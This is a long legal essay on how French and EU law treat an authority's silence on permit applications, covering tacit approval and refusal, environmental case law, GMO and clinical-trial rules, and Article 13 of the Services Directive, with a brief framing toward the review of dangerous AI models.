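# Tacit approval in EU services law and France's 2013 reform, and what the exceptions suggest for dangerous AI

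## What an authority's silence means in law, and France's rule of refusal from 1864

Many activities, such as building a house, opening a care home or installing cameras over a street, need permission from a public authority, which has a set time to answer each request. A silence rule sets the legal effect of a missed deadline. The applicant gets either a tacit approval or a tacit refusal, which can be challenged in court. French law long treated silence as a refusal. The European Union's Services Directive of 2006 pushed member states towards tacit approval for service businesses, and France made tacit approval its general rule in 2013. Both regimes included exceptions, many for risky activities, and these are relevant to any deadline for officials to review something dangerous, including a powerful AI model.

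### One applicant, no answer

*Conseil d'Etat, 3 février 1911, Sieur X* (1911) records that in January 1909 a man asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul a minister's refusal of his compensation claim. The minister, who was responsible for trade, industry and the post, had not answered the claim for more than four months, and the law treated this silence as a refusal.

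French administrative judges were willing early on to hold an authority liable for wrongful inaction, but they never developed a legal action against inaction itself. The law committee of the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, explains in *La proposition de loi visant à mettre l'administration au service des usagers* (2021) that someone entitled to a permit who got no reply therefore had no decision to put before the court. Judges closed this gap with a legal fiction. Once a fixed time had passed, the law presumed that the authority had decided. No official has drafted, signed or notified such a decision, but it is subject to the same rules as an explicit one, and a court can annul it.

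In France, the Prime Minister must issue the decrees that a new statute needs within a reasonable time. A citizen who wants to sue over a missing decree must first ask the Prime Minister for it, and can then challenge only the refusal, whether explicit or implied by silence.

The legal scholar Armand Desprairies, in *Le silence positif de l'administration en droit français*, sorts the remedies for official inaction into liability for the harm done, compulsion to act, and the fiction of a decision. Sweden and Britain prefer compulsion, in which a court orders the authority to take a position, according to Deguergue (2015), in *Le silence de l'Administration en droit administratif français*. The applicant has to sue, but should then get an answer from someone who has looked at the file. With the fiction of a decision, time alone produces the result, and Desprairies sees this as the whole appeal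 of tacit approval.

### What silence can mean, and how it can go wrong

A legislature that gives silence a legal meaning must still choose that meaning. The obvious options are approval and refusal, but the law could also extend the deadline automatically or transfer the file to another body for a decision. French law has some arrangements in between. When a local authority asks the prefect, the state's representative in the area, for a formal opinion on a point of law, three months of silence mean only that the prefect has taken no position. An authority examining a building permit application can extend the examination period by requesting missing documents in time.

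When an authority runs out of time, tacit approval gives the applicant a right to go ahead before anyone has finished checking, so it risks letting a harmful activity through. Tacit refusal risks holding up a harmless one. An automatic extension works much like a refusal while it lasts, except that the applicant has no decision to contest. Referral to a second body avoids both errors only if that body has the time and knowledge that the first one lacked.

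How often each error occurs depends partly on the default, since officials respond to it. Deguergue argues that under a rule of refusal, silence preserves the status quo and the authority has little reason to act. Under a rule of approval, it must at least check that the request has come to the right office and that the file is complete, because otherwise the applicant acquires rights automatically. Tacit approval therefore makes officials give requests some attention, but it may not be enough. She also reports the worry that examination will get worse if workloads grow and staff numbers do not.

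A mistaken tacit refusal is also easier to correct than a mistaken tacit approval, because the applicant it harms knows what was in the request and when the period ran out. A mistaken approval often harms people who never heard of it. The Sénat committee points out that without a written decision, third parties find it harder to learn of the approval in time to sue. Its example is a building project that infringes a neighbour's easement, which a proper look at the file could have revealed. The committee adds that tacit approval can treat applicants unequally. If an office loses one application and correctly refuses another just like it, the first applicant benefits from the office's mistake.

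### Refusal as a gain for applicants

The Sénat committee traces the tacit decision to nineteenth-century case law and cites the Conseil d'État's Anglade ruling of 28 January 1864. A decree followed on 2 November of that year, but Deguergue describes it as covering only ministers' rulings on appeals against their subordinates' decisions. If the minister did not rule within four months, the parties could treat the appeal as rejected and go to the Conseil d'État.

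A law of July 1900 extended this rule to every dispute that could reach the Conseil d'État only as a challenge to a decision. For its first 36 years the rule had covered only one type of appeal, so the usual statement that silence has meant refusal in France since 1864 is slightly oversimplified. Deguergue and the Sénat's 2021 paper date the law to 17 July, while *Bilan d'application de la loi n° 2013-1005 du 12 novembre 2013*, a review of the later reform by the senators Portelli and Sueur (2015), gives 7 July.

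The 1900 law's rule of refusal helped applicants by ending what the jurist Maurice Hauriou called the administration's "privilege of silence". Applicants who got no answer still had no permit, but they could sue, which they could not do before the rule.

The Conseil d'État took care to keep that route open. The 1900 law required authorities to give claimants a receipt proving the date from which the four months ran. If the receipt had been the only accepted proof, an authority could have prevented the period from starting by withholding it. The court also accepted other evidence, such as a bailiff's report, a minister's admission or the post office's slip for a registered letter, and in 1920 it held that the receipt requirement served only to prove delivery and its date with certainty. The time limits for suing also favoured claimants. From 1905, an explicit refusal that arrived after the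 tacit one gave the claimant a fresh two months to sue. For compensation claims, a decree of 1965 started the time limit only when the authority notified an explicit refusal, so an authority that stayed silent could be sued until the debt itself lapsed after four years.

The rule was also prudent. According to the Sénat committee, treating silence as refusal meant that nobody acquired rights without the competent authority's express consent. Of the two errors, France preferred delaying harmless projects to letting harmful ones start through an oversight. This was hard on applicants, because a tacit refusal let them sue but gave them no permit, and it did little to make officials examine their applications.

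The 1900 law referred only to a period passing without a decision. A statute of 7 June 1956 was the first to provide explicitly that silence amounts to rejection. The law of 12 April 2000 on citizens' dealings with the administration cut the period from four months to two.

The two high courts disagreed about whether the government could create tacit approvals without parliament. The Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes against the constitution, held in 1969 that tacit refusal was a general principle of law, so only parliament could depart from it. The Conseil d'État held in 1970 that it was merely a rule of procedure, which the government could set aside by decree. The 2000 law made this dispute less pressing by keeping refusal as the rule and authorising the government to make exceptions by decree. In 2001, with that authority in place, the Conseil d'État accepted that the rule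 was a general principle.

### Tacit approval by exception

Tacit approval of building work is older than the rule of refusal. An 1852 decree on the streets of Paris required builders to deposit a plan with the prefect, and they could start work if he raised no objection on health grounds within twenty days (Eyrolles, *Le permis de construire*, 2007). Denis Piveteau, advising the Conseil d'État in a 2004 case, called this decree the ancestor of the French building permit and observed that it provided only for tacit approval. Chabert quotes him in *La maîtrise des délais* (2015), a paper on planning deadlines.

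The modern planning code keeps the principle. The authority has two months to decide on an application to build a house and three months for most other buildings, according to course material from UNJF, a French online law school. If it doesn't notify the applicant of a decision in that time, the applicant has a permit.

Cases that Chabert collects show how strictly the courts apply this. A property owner in Avignon declared a plan for a two-metre boundary wall, and the town asked for further documents, which would normally have interrupted the period. The administrative court in Nîmes found that the file already gave the wall's height and materials, so the request had no effect. The owner had therefore held a tacit approval since 11 November 2012, and the town broke the planning code by objecting fifteen days later. In the 2004 case, the Conseil d'État held that a tacit permit can arise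 even if the authority's letter wrongly told the applicant that it could not.

An authority that missed the deadline could undo the approval only by withdrawing it. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 93575*, the government confirmed that an authority could withdraw a tacit building permit only on the conditions of the 2000 law. According to Deguergue, the approval had to be unlawful, and the authority had to act within the two months allowed for a court challenge or, if someone had sued, before the court ruled. An authority therefore could not use withdrawal to stop a project that satisfied every written rule but turned out to be harmful.

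As an exception in planning law, silence does not mean approval where a project needs the binding consent of the state's heritage architect, for instance a demolition on a protected site (Le Moniteur, 2015). Other sensitive fields had no such protection. Deguergue cites a 1998 ruling on creating or extending social and medico-social institutions, for which six months of silence from the prefect meant authorisation.

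Estimates of how many tacit approvals existed before the 2013 reversal differ. The senators Portelli and Sueur give 400 procedures, with building permits as their main example. A 2019 government report, cited by the Sénat committee, gives 303, and some legal scholars give 500. The senators' figure would be only about one in nine of the 3,600 state procedures that the government later inventoried, but that is still many exceptions to the rule that silence means refusal, which two high courts called a general principle.

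### The 1995 decision on cameras

A dispute over video surveillance raised the constitutional question of how far parliament could go in adding to them. A security bill of 1994 set up a licensing scheme for cameras filming public streets, and for cameras in premises open to the public that were especially at risk of assault or theft. The prefect would authorise each installation, normally after consulting a local commission chaired by a judge. One sentence of article 10 added that an application would count as granted if the prefect did not answer within four months. Members of both houses referred the bill to the Constitutional Council, which ruled on 18 January 1995.

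The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 94-352 DC* (1995) accepted the scheme as a whole because of its safeguards. Operators had to tell the public about the cameras, could not film the inside of buildings, and had to destroy recordings within a month unless they were needed for a criminal investigation. People could ask to see recordings that concerned them, and breaches were criminal offences.

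The Council struck the sentence setting the four-month rule out of article 10 and left the rest of the article in place. It confirmed that parliament may depart from the general principle that silence means refusal. But because cameras carry risks for individual liberty, it held that parliament could not make permission to install them depend on the administration's diligence. Doing so would deprive the constitutional principles at stake of their legal guarantees.

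The reasoning makes most sense given that several of the safeguards were set in the permit itself. The prefect had to prescribe all useful precautions there, in particular about who could operate the system or watch the images. A tacit approval has no text, so it cannot prescribe anything. The government later defended the result on similar lines. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, it told a member of parliament that no camera should go up before someone has verified the guarantees that the law requires. It answered applicants' concerns about delay by saying that it regularly instructs prefects to handle such files promptly, which is a much weaker incentive than a deadline with consequences.

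The decision rests on individual liberty and does not deal with dangers to health or the environment, so it cannot by itself show that hazardous activities need an explicit decision. It does establish that the risk of an activity can be a reason to rule out tacit approval, however slow the authority may be. Parliament wrote a broader version into the law of 2000, which barred the government from creating a tacit approval by decree where this would conflict with France's international commitments, public order, the protection of liberties or other constitutional principles. The law of 2013, which made tacit approval the general rule, kept that list and added national security.

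## EU rulings and laws that required explicit decisions for hazardous activities

The 1995 ruling on cameras protected liberties and applied only in France, while the limits on tacit approval for pollution came from European law. From the 1970s the European Community, which later became the EU, adopted environmental directives, which each member state must carry out through its own legislation. Many directives allowed a polluting activity only with a permit. By 2001, five years before the Services Directive, the Community's highest court, the Court of Justice, had ruled out tacit approval under five of these environmental directives.

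### Groundwater: a permit has to follow an investigation

The leading early case concerned Directive 80/68 on groundwater, which divided pollutants into list I, including mercury, cadmium and cyanides, and list II, including lead, zinc and ammonia. Member states had to keep list I substances out of groundwater and limit list II substances enough to avoid pollution (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1980). They had to ban all direct discharges of list I substances. All other discharges needed an authorisation, which could be granted only after a survey of the receiving environment, according to a recital reproduced by the legal database Lexploria. Article 7 required the investigation to cover the local hydrogeology, the soil's ability to purify the discharge, and the risk to the groundwater.

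Italy relied on a general water pollution law, No 319 of 1976, under which silence could count as authorisation to discharge. Van Gerven, the Court's adviser in the case, agreed with the European Commission, which had brought it, that this law permitted all discharges under certain conditions (*Opinion of Mr Advocate General Van Gerven delivered on 25 September 1990*). In February 1991 the Court held in *Commission v Italy* (C-360/87) that tacit authorisation was incompatible with the directive. A parallel judgment against Germany (C-131/88), quoted in the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Belgium* (2001), states the reason most clearly. After each investigation, and in light of its results, the authority must adopt an express measure, either a prohibition or an authorisation.

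The argument is that an authority cannot assess a discharge by staying silent. The directive allows a discharge only after an investigation, and the decision must depend on the findings. But a deadline expires whether the survey found solid clay, found a source of drinking water or never took place, so an approval that arises from the deadline cannot be based on the findings.

According to *Groundwater* (2022), part of a guide by the Institute for European Environmental Policy, the directive also required a state that intended to authorise a discharge into cross-border groundwater to first inform the other states concerned, and to consult them if one of them asked. An authority that has overlooked an application does not intend to authorise anything, so it has no occasion to inform the other states.

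### Belgium's tacit permits

In the Belgian regions of Flanders and Wallonia, the law treated an application as refused if the first authority did not decide in time. If the authority at the second level also missed its deadline, the applicant had a permit. The Commission objected in July 1998 and sued in June 2000. On 14 June 2001, the Court found that Belgium had failed to implement five directives properly.

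| Directive | Subject | Articles breached | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75/442 | Waste | 9 | Authorisation before the activity |
| 76/464 | Dangerous substances discharged into water | 3, 4, 5, 7 | Authorisation before the activity |
| 80/68 | Groundwater | 3, 4, 5, 7, 10 | Authorisation before the activity |
| 84/360 | Air pollution from industrial plants | 3, 4, 9, 10 | Authorisation before the activity |
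| 85/337 | Environmental impact assessment | 2, 8 | Assessment before authorisation |

The Court reasoned that four of the directives set up systems of prior authorisation and the fifth requires an assessment before authorisation. It concluded that national authorities must examine every request individually, and that tacit authorisation is incompatible with that duty.

The Court's reasoning leaves a logical gap, because an authority could examine a request thoroughly, find nothing wrong and let the period run out. The Flemish Government made much the same argument before the case reached the Court. It said that tacit permits were few, and that officials made sure every request was examined thoroughly because they knew what would happen if they missed a deadline. Deguergue makes a similar point, that a rule of tacit approval forces officials to open the file. The Court did not address the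 Flemish argument, since Belgium no longer disputed the breach and pleaded only that new regional legislation was on its way.

I think the Flemish argument fails all the same.

A tacit permit arises only when officials have not decided by the deadline, so the care they usually take is poor evidence of how they handled that file. A neighbour or a court also could not tell whether officials had examined the file and chosen not to respond, or had lost it.

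The judgment condemned tacit authorisation but not the first-level rule that treated silence as refusal. Read strictly, the formula from the German case also requires prohibitions to be express, but a tacit refusal does not allow waste into the water. Belgium was slow to comply, and in July 2003 Agence Europe (2003) reported that the Commission had sent another formal warning urging it to carry out the ruling in full.

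### Why a pollution permit needs a text

A 2008 French case added a second reason for explicit decisions. In July 2006 the government had moved freshwater fish farms to a declaration scheme under water law, though farms producing more than 20 tonnes a year still needed authorisation under separate rules. Under the scheme, a farmer who sent the prefect a complete declaration could start work after two months if the prefect did not object. A river protection association challenged the change, and the Conseil d'État asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed it.

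Fish farm waste contains ammonia and nitrites. Directive 2006/11 required prior authorisation for discharges of these substances, in the same words as its predecessor, Directive 76/464. The French, Italian and Dutch governments defended the scheme on the grounds that it applied to farms the authorities regarded as low polluters, simplified procedures, and freed inspectors for other work. The prefect could also set limits for a particular farm.

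In *Association nationale pour la protection des eaux et rivières* (2008), the CJEU rejected this defence. The directive made no exception for low polluters, and each authorisation had to specify emission standards for the particular discharge. The authority needed to know the actual state of the water to calculate those standards. A tacit approval contains no standards, and the Court held that general rules for all fish farms could not replace standards set for each discharge. The French camera permits had raised the same difficulty.

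This second reason is narrower than the first, because it depends on what the legislature wants a permit to contain. The Water Framework Directive of 2000, which was due to replace Directive 2006/11 in December 2013, allows registration under general binding rules instead of a permit for some discharges. The Court acknowledged this but held that a state could not adopt registration without the surveys and programmes of measures that accompany it in that directive.

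### Later disputes in Italy

Italian courts have repeatedly rejected tacit approval for activities involving hazardous waste. A 1991 law of the Friuli-Venezia Giulia region treated applications to store toxic waste temporarily as approved if 30 days passed without a reasoned refusal. Italy's constitutional court, the Corte costituzionale, considered this law in ruling 306 of 1992. In ruling 437 of the same year, it recalled its conclusion that such storage needs express and specific authorisation, after checks that remove any danger to health. The court upheld another challenge to tacit authorisation of toxic waste storage in 1993. In July 2025, Italy's highest ordinary court ruled that tacit approval does not apply to permits for discharging industrial waste water, according to Regione del Veneto's *Corte di Cassazione, sez. III, 28 Luglio 2025, n. 27670*, a note for local authorities.

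A Sicilian case shows that ruling out tacit approval does not always stop a project. Italy's defence ministry wanted to maintain a naval radio station used by the United States at Niscemi, inside a protected nature site. The town had to assess the work's effects on the site. It did not attend the authorities' final meeting because it was still waiting for two opinions. The ministry took its absence as unconditional consent.

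The regional appeal court ruled in March 2024 that the town's silence counted as dissent, because EU law on habitats required an express assessment. It then held that the ministry could override this dissent for imperative reasons of public interest, and allowed the ministry's appeal. Capra and Persico (2024), in *V.Inc.A. e silenzio-assenso endoprocedimentale*, call the solution highly creative. Italian law treats an authority's absence from such a meeting as consent, and they argue that only the constitutional court may review that statute's validity.

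EU legislation could also change which activities require an explicit decision. In 2026 guidance, the European Commission describes its proposed regulation on faster environmental assessments, which includes provisions on "tacit agreement" for strategic sectors.

### Four risk classes for modified micro-organisms

The environmental cases concerned directives that required a permit for every activity they covered. Under the EU's law on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, the effect of an authority's silence instead depends on how hazardous the work is. Contained use means work in laboratories and factories behind physical barriers. Directive 90/219 set up the system in 1990, a 1998 amendment introduced the present four hazard classes, and Directive 2009/41 restated the whole law.

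The user assesses the risk and assigns the work to a class. Before using any premises for the first time, the user must also notify the authority. Articles 7 to 9 then set these rules:

| Class | Risk | First work at this level on the premises | Later work on the same premises | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | May start after notification of the premises; no waiting period | No further notification; the user keeps the risk assessment on record | None, since no decision is necessary |
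| 2 | Low | May start 45 days after notification, or earlier if the authority agrees | May start immediately after a new notification | Work may go ahead |
| 3 | Moderate | Needs written consent; decision due within 90 days | Needs written consent; decision due within 45 days | Work may not start |
| 4 | High | Needs written consent; decision due within 90 days | Needs written consent; decision due within 45 days | Work may not start |

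The shorter period for classes 3 and 4 applies only if the premises have already met the consent requirements for the same class or a higher one. A class 2 user who is free to start at once can still ask for a formal decision, which the authority must give within 45 days. Under Article 10, the periods pause while the authority consults the public or waits for information it has requested.

For classes 3 and 4, the authority has a deadline, but the user does not gain permission if the authority misses it. This protects the public but disadvantages the user, because the directive itself provides no remedy for a late answer. For the lower classes, the directive allows some work to start without close government review.

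The scheme depends on the user's own initial classification. If a laboratory wrongly puts class 3 work in class 2, it could start after 45 days of silence from the authority. To reduce this risk, the directive requires the user, in case of doubt, to apply the stricter protective measures unless the authority agrees that there is enough evidence for weaker ones. The authority must also check that the classification is correct, and it can ask the user to change it or suspend the work. But that check requires an official to read the notification in time, which may not happen when silence counts as approval. Any graded scheme, including one for AI models, would face this problem.

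### Clinical trials: from written authorisation to a shared assessment

Directive 2001/20 on clinical trials of medicines made a similar distinction. One of its recitals reads "As a rule, authorisation should be implicit", with explicit authorisation reserved for exceptional cases that raise especially complex problems. Under Article 9, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) could not start without a favourable opinion from an ethics committee. The national medicines authority also had up to 60 days to object, and its silence counted as approval.

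Trials of gene therapy, somatic cell therapy and any medicine containing genetically modified organisms needed the authority's written authorisation. The authority could take 30 extra days to review these products, and another 90 if it consulted an expert committee, for a maximum of 180 days. The directive set no time limit for therapies using living animal cells. Each member state could also choose to require written authorisation for an intermediate group of products, including medicines with active ingredients of human or animal origin. The legislature thus gave reviewers more time for the products it considered hardest to judge and ruled out approval by silence for them.

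Regulation 536/2014, which has applied since January 2022, dropped the requirement of written authorisation for gene and cell therapies. Its recitals say that tacit authorisation should remain so that authorities keep to the timelines. But the regulation changed what is approved when an authority doesn't reply in time. One member state, the reporting state, assesses the scientific part of the application (Part I) for all the countries where the trial will take place. It has 45 days from validation of the application, plus up to 50 more to consult experts on advanced therapies and certain other biotechnology products. Requests for further information can add up to 31 days. Each country separately assesses Part II, which covers matters such as informed consent, recruitment and the suitability of trial sites.

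Each country then has five days to notify the sponsor of its decision. If it misses this deadline, the conclusion on Part I becomes its decision under Article 8(6). That conclusion can be favourable, favourable with conditions, or negative, so the effect of silence depends on what an assessor found. This addresses much of the objection in the groundwater case. If the reporting state never completes Part I, the other countries have no conclusion to adopt. An application also lapses if the sponsor does not supply requested information in time.

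Part II, which each country assesses itself, is less secure because Article 8(6) refers only to the conclusion on Part I. On its wording, a country that neglected Part II might authorise a trial without having checked the consent forms or the hospital. However, the regulation requires an ethical review of every trial, and a country must refuse authorisation if its ethics committee has issued a negative opinion valid for the whole country. The regulation also leaves the directive on genetically modified micro-organisms in force, so a gene therapy trial involving class 3 work still needs official written consent for that work.

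## How Article 13 of the Services Directive turns silence into approval

The EU laws on pollution, micro-organisms and clinical trials each set the legal effect of an authority's silence in one field. *Directive 2006/123/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), usually called the Services Directive, set it for most service businesses, including architects, hotels, builders, amusement parks and computer programmers. The EU adopted it on 12 December 2006 and gave member states until 28 December 2009 to bring their laws into line. The EU wanted a single market where a business could set up or sell its services in any member state. The legislature saw long and unpredictable permit procedures as one of the main obstacles, especially for small firms.

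Recital 43 of the preamble calls for the "limitation of the obligation of prior authorisation to cases in which it is essential", and for tacit approval after a certain time (full text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency). Governments were to abolish nonessential permits and prevent long delays in deciding on the rest.

### When a state may require a permit at all

Article 9 lets a state require authorisation for a service only if the scheme does not discriminate against the provider, an overriding reason relating to the public interest justifies it, and no less restrictive measure would achieve the same goal. The usual milder measure is to let the business open and inspect it later. Under Article 9, this may not be enough, in particular where an inspection "would take place too late to be genuinely effective". According to Recital 54, that depends on whether inspectors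 could still find the service's defects afterwards, and on the dangers of skipping an earlier check. An inspector can discover a travel agency's misleading contracts after it opens, and the customers can get their money back, but a badly built roller coaster may injure its first passengers before anyone inspects it.

In a non-binding handbook to help governments apply the directive, the European Commission (2007) advises that states can often abolish a permit or replace it with monitoring or a simple declaration by the business. But if the business has to wait for a period to see whether the authority objects, the Commission counts the procedure as an authorisation scheme subject to Article 9, even if the state calls it a declaration. The French fish farm rules of 2006 worked this way, with a two-month wait.

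In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 9 to a French permit for short-term lets. The company Cali Apartments and another landlord had repeatedly let studios through Airbnb without the permit. The stated justification for the permit was a shortage of affordable long-term rental housing, and Agence Europe reported that the Court found the requirement compatible with the directive. The case shows that a permit can be justified even if the harm it prevents isn't physical.

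Article 9 does not apply where another EU law already governs the need for a permit. The handbook gives the example of the waste directive, which itself requires authorisation for certain activities, so a state does not have to justify that requirement again. According to the handbook, Articles 10 to 13 still apply to anything the waste directive leaves open, including the procedure. This would bring back tacit approval for waste permits, which the Court ruled out in the Belgian case of 2001, if Article 3 of the Services Directive did not give priority to the more specific EU law in a conflict. Authorities must therefore still examine each waste application and decide it expressly.

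### From a complete file to the deadline

If a permit passes the Article 9 test, the authority still normally grants it by explicit decision. Article 10(5) requires the authority to grant the permit as soon as an "appropriate examination" has shown that the applicant meets the conditions. Article 13 governs how long the authority may take and what happens if it takes longer.

Under Article 13(3), the authority must process an application as quickly as possible, and always within a reasonable period that the state has fixed and published in advance. The directive gives no number of days. According to the handbook, the reasonable length depends on how complex the procedure is, and a state may set different periods for different permits. A state that considers an activity hard to assess can therefore give its officials more time without abandoning tacit approval.

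The period starts only when the applicant has submitted all the documents. Applicants may send them to the authority or to a "point of single contact", an office or website through which a business can complete all its formalities. According to the handbook, if they use the contact point, the period starts when the contact point receives the full file, so the applicant doesn't lose time if it is slow to forward the file.

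The authority may extend the period once, for a limited time, if the complexity of the issue justifies it. A staff shortage would not justify an extension, because it does not make the issue more complex. The authority must give reasons for the extension and its length, and notify the applicant before the original period expires. The directive sets no maximum length for the extension.

Under Article 13(4), if the authority does not respond within the original or extended period, "authorisation shall be deemed to have been granted". The applicant does not have to go to court or send a reminder.

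Article 13 makes tacit approval depend on a missing response rather than a missing decision. It is more convincing to count only a decision or a valid extension as a response than to read the word literally. On a literal reading, an official could prevent tacit approval by writing that the file was still under review. The limits on extensions would then be pointless, because an authority could gain time without giving reasons or setting a new date.

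Paragraph 5 requires the authority to acknowledge every application as quickly as possible. The acknowledgement must state the period for a decision, the available means of redress and, where tacit approval applies, that silence will count as authorisation. Article 13 does not require the authority to issue a certificate once tacit approval has arisen, so the applicant may have to rely on the acknowledgement and the date to show a bank or landlord that the authorisation exists.

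If the file is incomplete, paragraph 6 requires the authority to tell the applicant as quickly as possible which documents are missing and how this may affect the period. If the authority rejects a request for breaking the rules of procedure, paragraph 7 requires it to tell the applicant as quickly as possible. According to the handbook, this lets the applicant decide quickly whether to take legal action. A rejection also counts as a response, so it prevents tacit approval.

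None of these paragraphs covers what happens if the authority fails to point out a missing document. If the applicant left out something the published rules required, the period never started, and the applicant may be waiting for an approval that will not come. If the authority asks late for something it did not need, the applicant can argue that the file was complete all along. The property owner in Avignon won his dispute over the boundary wall with that argument, though under French planning law.

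### A worked example

Suppose a member state requires a permit for indoor climbing centres, has not exempted them from tacit approval, and gives the authority 60 days to decide. The directive has no rule for counting the days, so suppose also that national law counts calendar days, starting the day after the file is complete.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 March | The operator applies but leaves out the evacuation plan | The period does not start |
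| Wednesday 4 March | The authority acknowledges the application and asks for the plan | The period still does not start |
| Monday 16 March | The operator submits the plan, which completes the file | The 60 days begin to run and will end on Friday 15 May |
| Monday 11 May | The authority notifies a 21-day extension because the wall's unusual structure needs further calculations | The period will now end on Friday 5 June |
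| Friday 5 June | The day ends without a response | The period expires |
| Saturday 6 June | None | The operator has a tacit approval and may open |
| Tuesday 9 June | A letter of refusal arrives | The refusal comes too late to prevent the approval |

If the file had been complete on 2 March and the authority had not extended the period, it would have ended on 1 May and the operator could have opened on 2 May. The missing plan delayed the opening by 14 days and the extension by another 21.

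The authority has to send the extension notice before the original period ends. If it had sent the notice on 18 May, the period would already have expired, and the operator would have held an approval since 16 May. A second extension, sent on 3 June, would also have had no effect, because the directive allows only one.

The letter of 9 June raises a harder problem if the calculations show that the wall is unsafe. Article 11(4) preserves a state's power to revoke a permit when the conditions for it "are no longer met". This wording fits an operator whose standards have slipped better than one who never met the conditions and received approval only because the authority was late. To undo that late approval, the authority would have to rely on national law on withdrawal, which in France set short time limits. Under Article 10(6), it would also have to give full reasons for the withdrawal, and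 the operator could challenge the decision in court.

The example also exposes a tension between Articles 9 and 13. Article 9 lets the state require this permit only because an inspection after opening could come too late. Yet if the authority misses its deadline, Article 13 treats the permit as granted, and the authority can then inspect only after opening. The Commission's handbook says tacit approval always leaves enough time, because the state should set the period according to how long an examination takes, the period starts only once the file is complete, and the authority can extend it in difficult cases. This is a fair defence of the design, but it does not cover lost files or offices that receive far more applications than the legislature expected when it set the period. In those cases the public depends on whatever other safety rules apply to the business.

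### Services outside the directive

The first way to avoid Article 13(4) is for the service to lie outside the directive altogether. Article 2 excludes these activities:

- healthcare, whether public or private
- transport, including ports, taxis and ambulances
- financial services such as banking, insurance and pensions
- electronic communications, for matters that other EU directives cover
- temporary work agencies and private security
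- broadcasting, cinema and gambling
- some social services, including social housing and childcare, if the state, a provider with a state mandate or a recognised charity supplies them
- non-economic services of general interest, such as free state schooling
- notaries, bailiffs and the exercise of official authority

The directive does not apply to taxation either.

Danger accounts for only some of the exclusions on this list. According to the preamble, the legislature left out financial services because they had their own EU legislation, and gambling because it involves national policies on public order and consumer protection. Exclusion also does not prohibit tacit approval. The handbook says that states may apply the directive's principles to excluded services, and France had already allowed tacit approval of medico-social institutions.

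The limits of the excluded sectors matter because Article 13 applies to services just outside them. The healthcare exclusion covers treatment or assessment of patients by members of a regulated health profession. According to the handbook, the directive does cover the services of medical research centres, the maintenance of medical equipment and the work of vets. It also covers driving schools and car rental, although it excludes transport.

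In Femarbel, a 2013 case quoted in the European Commission's *Guide to the Case Law of the European Court of Justice* (2016), the Court took a similarly narrow view of the exclusion for social services. A private provider is outside the directive only if the state has given it a mandate, meaning a binding obligation to supply the service under specific conditions. Requiring every operator in a sector to have a licence is not enough. A private business caring for frail elderly people can therefore fall within the directive even though it needs a licence, unless its work counts as healthcare. A state that considers approval by silence too risky for such a business must justify an exception under Article 13(4).

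Some hazardous activities are outside the directive because they are not services. According to the handbook, making goods is not a service, but installing and repairing them is. Article 13 therefore does not cover a permit to manufacture chemicals, though it may cover a permit to maintain industrial equipment. Recital 9 also excludes general planning and building rules that private individuals must follow too. Those rules cover much of the field in which France had long used tacit approval.

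### "Different arrangements" in the public interest

For services covered by the directive, the second sentence of Article 13(4) allows "different arrangements" if an overriding reason relating to the public interest justifies them. It describes such reasons as "including a legitimate interest of third parties". Recital 63 gives the example of a national rule that treats silence as a refusal, which the applicant can challenge in court. The wording would also permit a rule that gives silence no effect and makes the applicant wait for a decision, as with the two highest classes of modified micro-organisms.

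Article 4(8) defines overriding reasons as those that the Court of Justice has recognised in its case law. It names the following:

- public policy, public security, public safety and public health
- the protection of consumers, recipients of services and workers
- the protection of the environment and the urban environment, and the health of animals
- fair trading and the fight against fraud
- the financial balance of the social security system
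- intellectual property, and the national historic and artistic heritage
- social and cultural policy objectives

Recital 40 adds other grounds to the definition, such as road safety and the protection of creditors, and says that the concept may continue to evolve. Neither the definition nor the recital lists officials' workload. The grounds also have limits. Recital 41 explains that public policy covers protection against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The handbook notes that, under the Court's case law, economic aims such as protecting existing firms from competition cannot justify a restriction.

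The main difficulty is that Article 9 uses the same phrase, so every permit that a state may lawfully keep already rests on an overriding reason relating to the public interest. If that reason were also enough to rule out tacit approval, a state could exempt every permit, and the first sentence of Article 13(4) would have no effect. The reason therefore has to justify the departure from tacit approval as well as the permit itself. For the climbing centre, the state would need to explain both why the centre needs a permit and why public safety requires an engineer's explicit approval.

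The handbook supports this narrower reading. It refers to "specific cases" and gives only one example, activities with a potentially lasting impact on the environment. It doesn't explain the choice, but the word "lasting" suggests a reason. An authority that finds a mistake can withdraw a tacit approval and close the business. That may be remedy enough if customers have only lost money, but it wouldn't reverse lasting environmental damage, such as a polluted aquifer. On this view, the best candidates for an exception are activities whose harm would remain after the authority had corrected its error. According to the European Commission's *Services Directive Handbook/Proportionality Test Directive Guidance* (2022), the updated edition published that December takes account of later case law and legislation.

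The directive does not define "a legitimate interest of third parties", and the list in Article 4(8) does not include the phrase. It seems to cover people who have no part in the exchange between applicant and authority, such as the neighbour in the French Sénat committee's example. The word "including" makes their interest one kind of overriding reason, so a state probably cannot rely on it where the effect on others is trivial. Almost any business affects somebody, so a looser reading would again let states avoid tacit approval in nearly every case.

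A state that makes an exception keeps most of its other duties. Under the handbook, procedures must still be fast, and decisions must be reasoned and open to challenge. The duty to give reasons is hard to reconcile with tacit refusal, the alternative that recital 63 expressly permits. Article 10(6) requires full reasons for any refusal, and the handbook treats standard phrases as insufficient, but a refusal by silence gives no reasons at all. National law could reduce the conflict by requiring the authority to explain its refusal when the applicant asks. A rule that requires an explicit decision avoids this problem, but the applicant then needs another remedy if the decision never comes.

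Court rulings help only indirectly with Article 13(4). The Commission's 2016 guide has entries on the interpretation of Articles 10, 11, 14, 16, 17 and 24, but none on Article 13. In July 2016, Advocate General Wathelet advised the Court on a dispute between several businesses and Westminster City Council in London (*Opinion of Advocate General Wathelet*, 2016). He described it as the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 13(2), which concerns application fees rather than the effect of silence.

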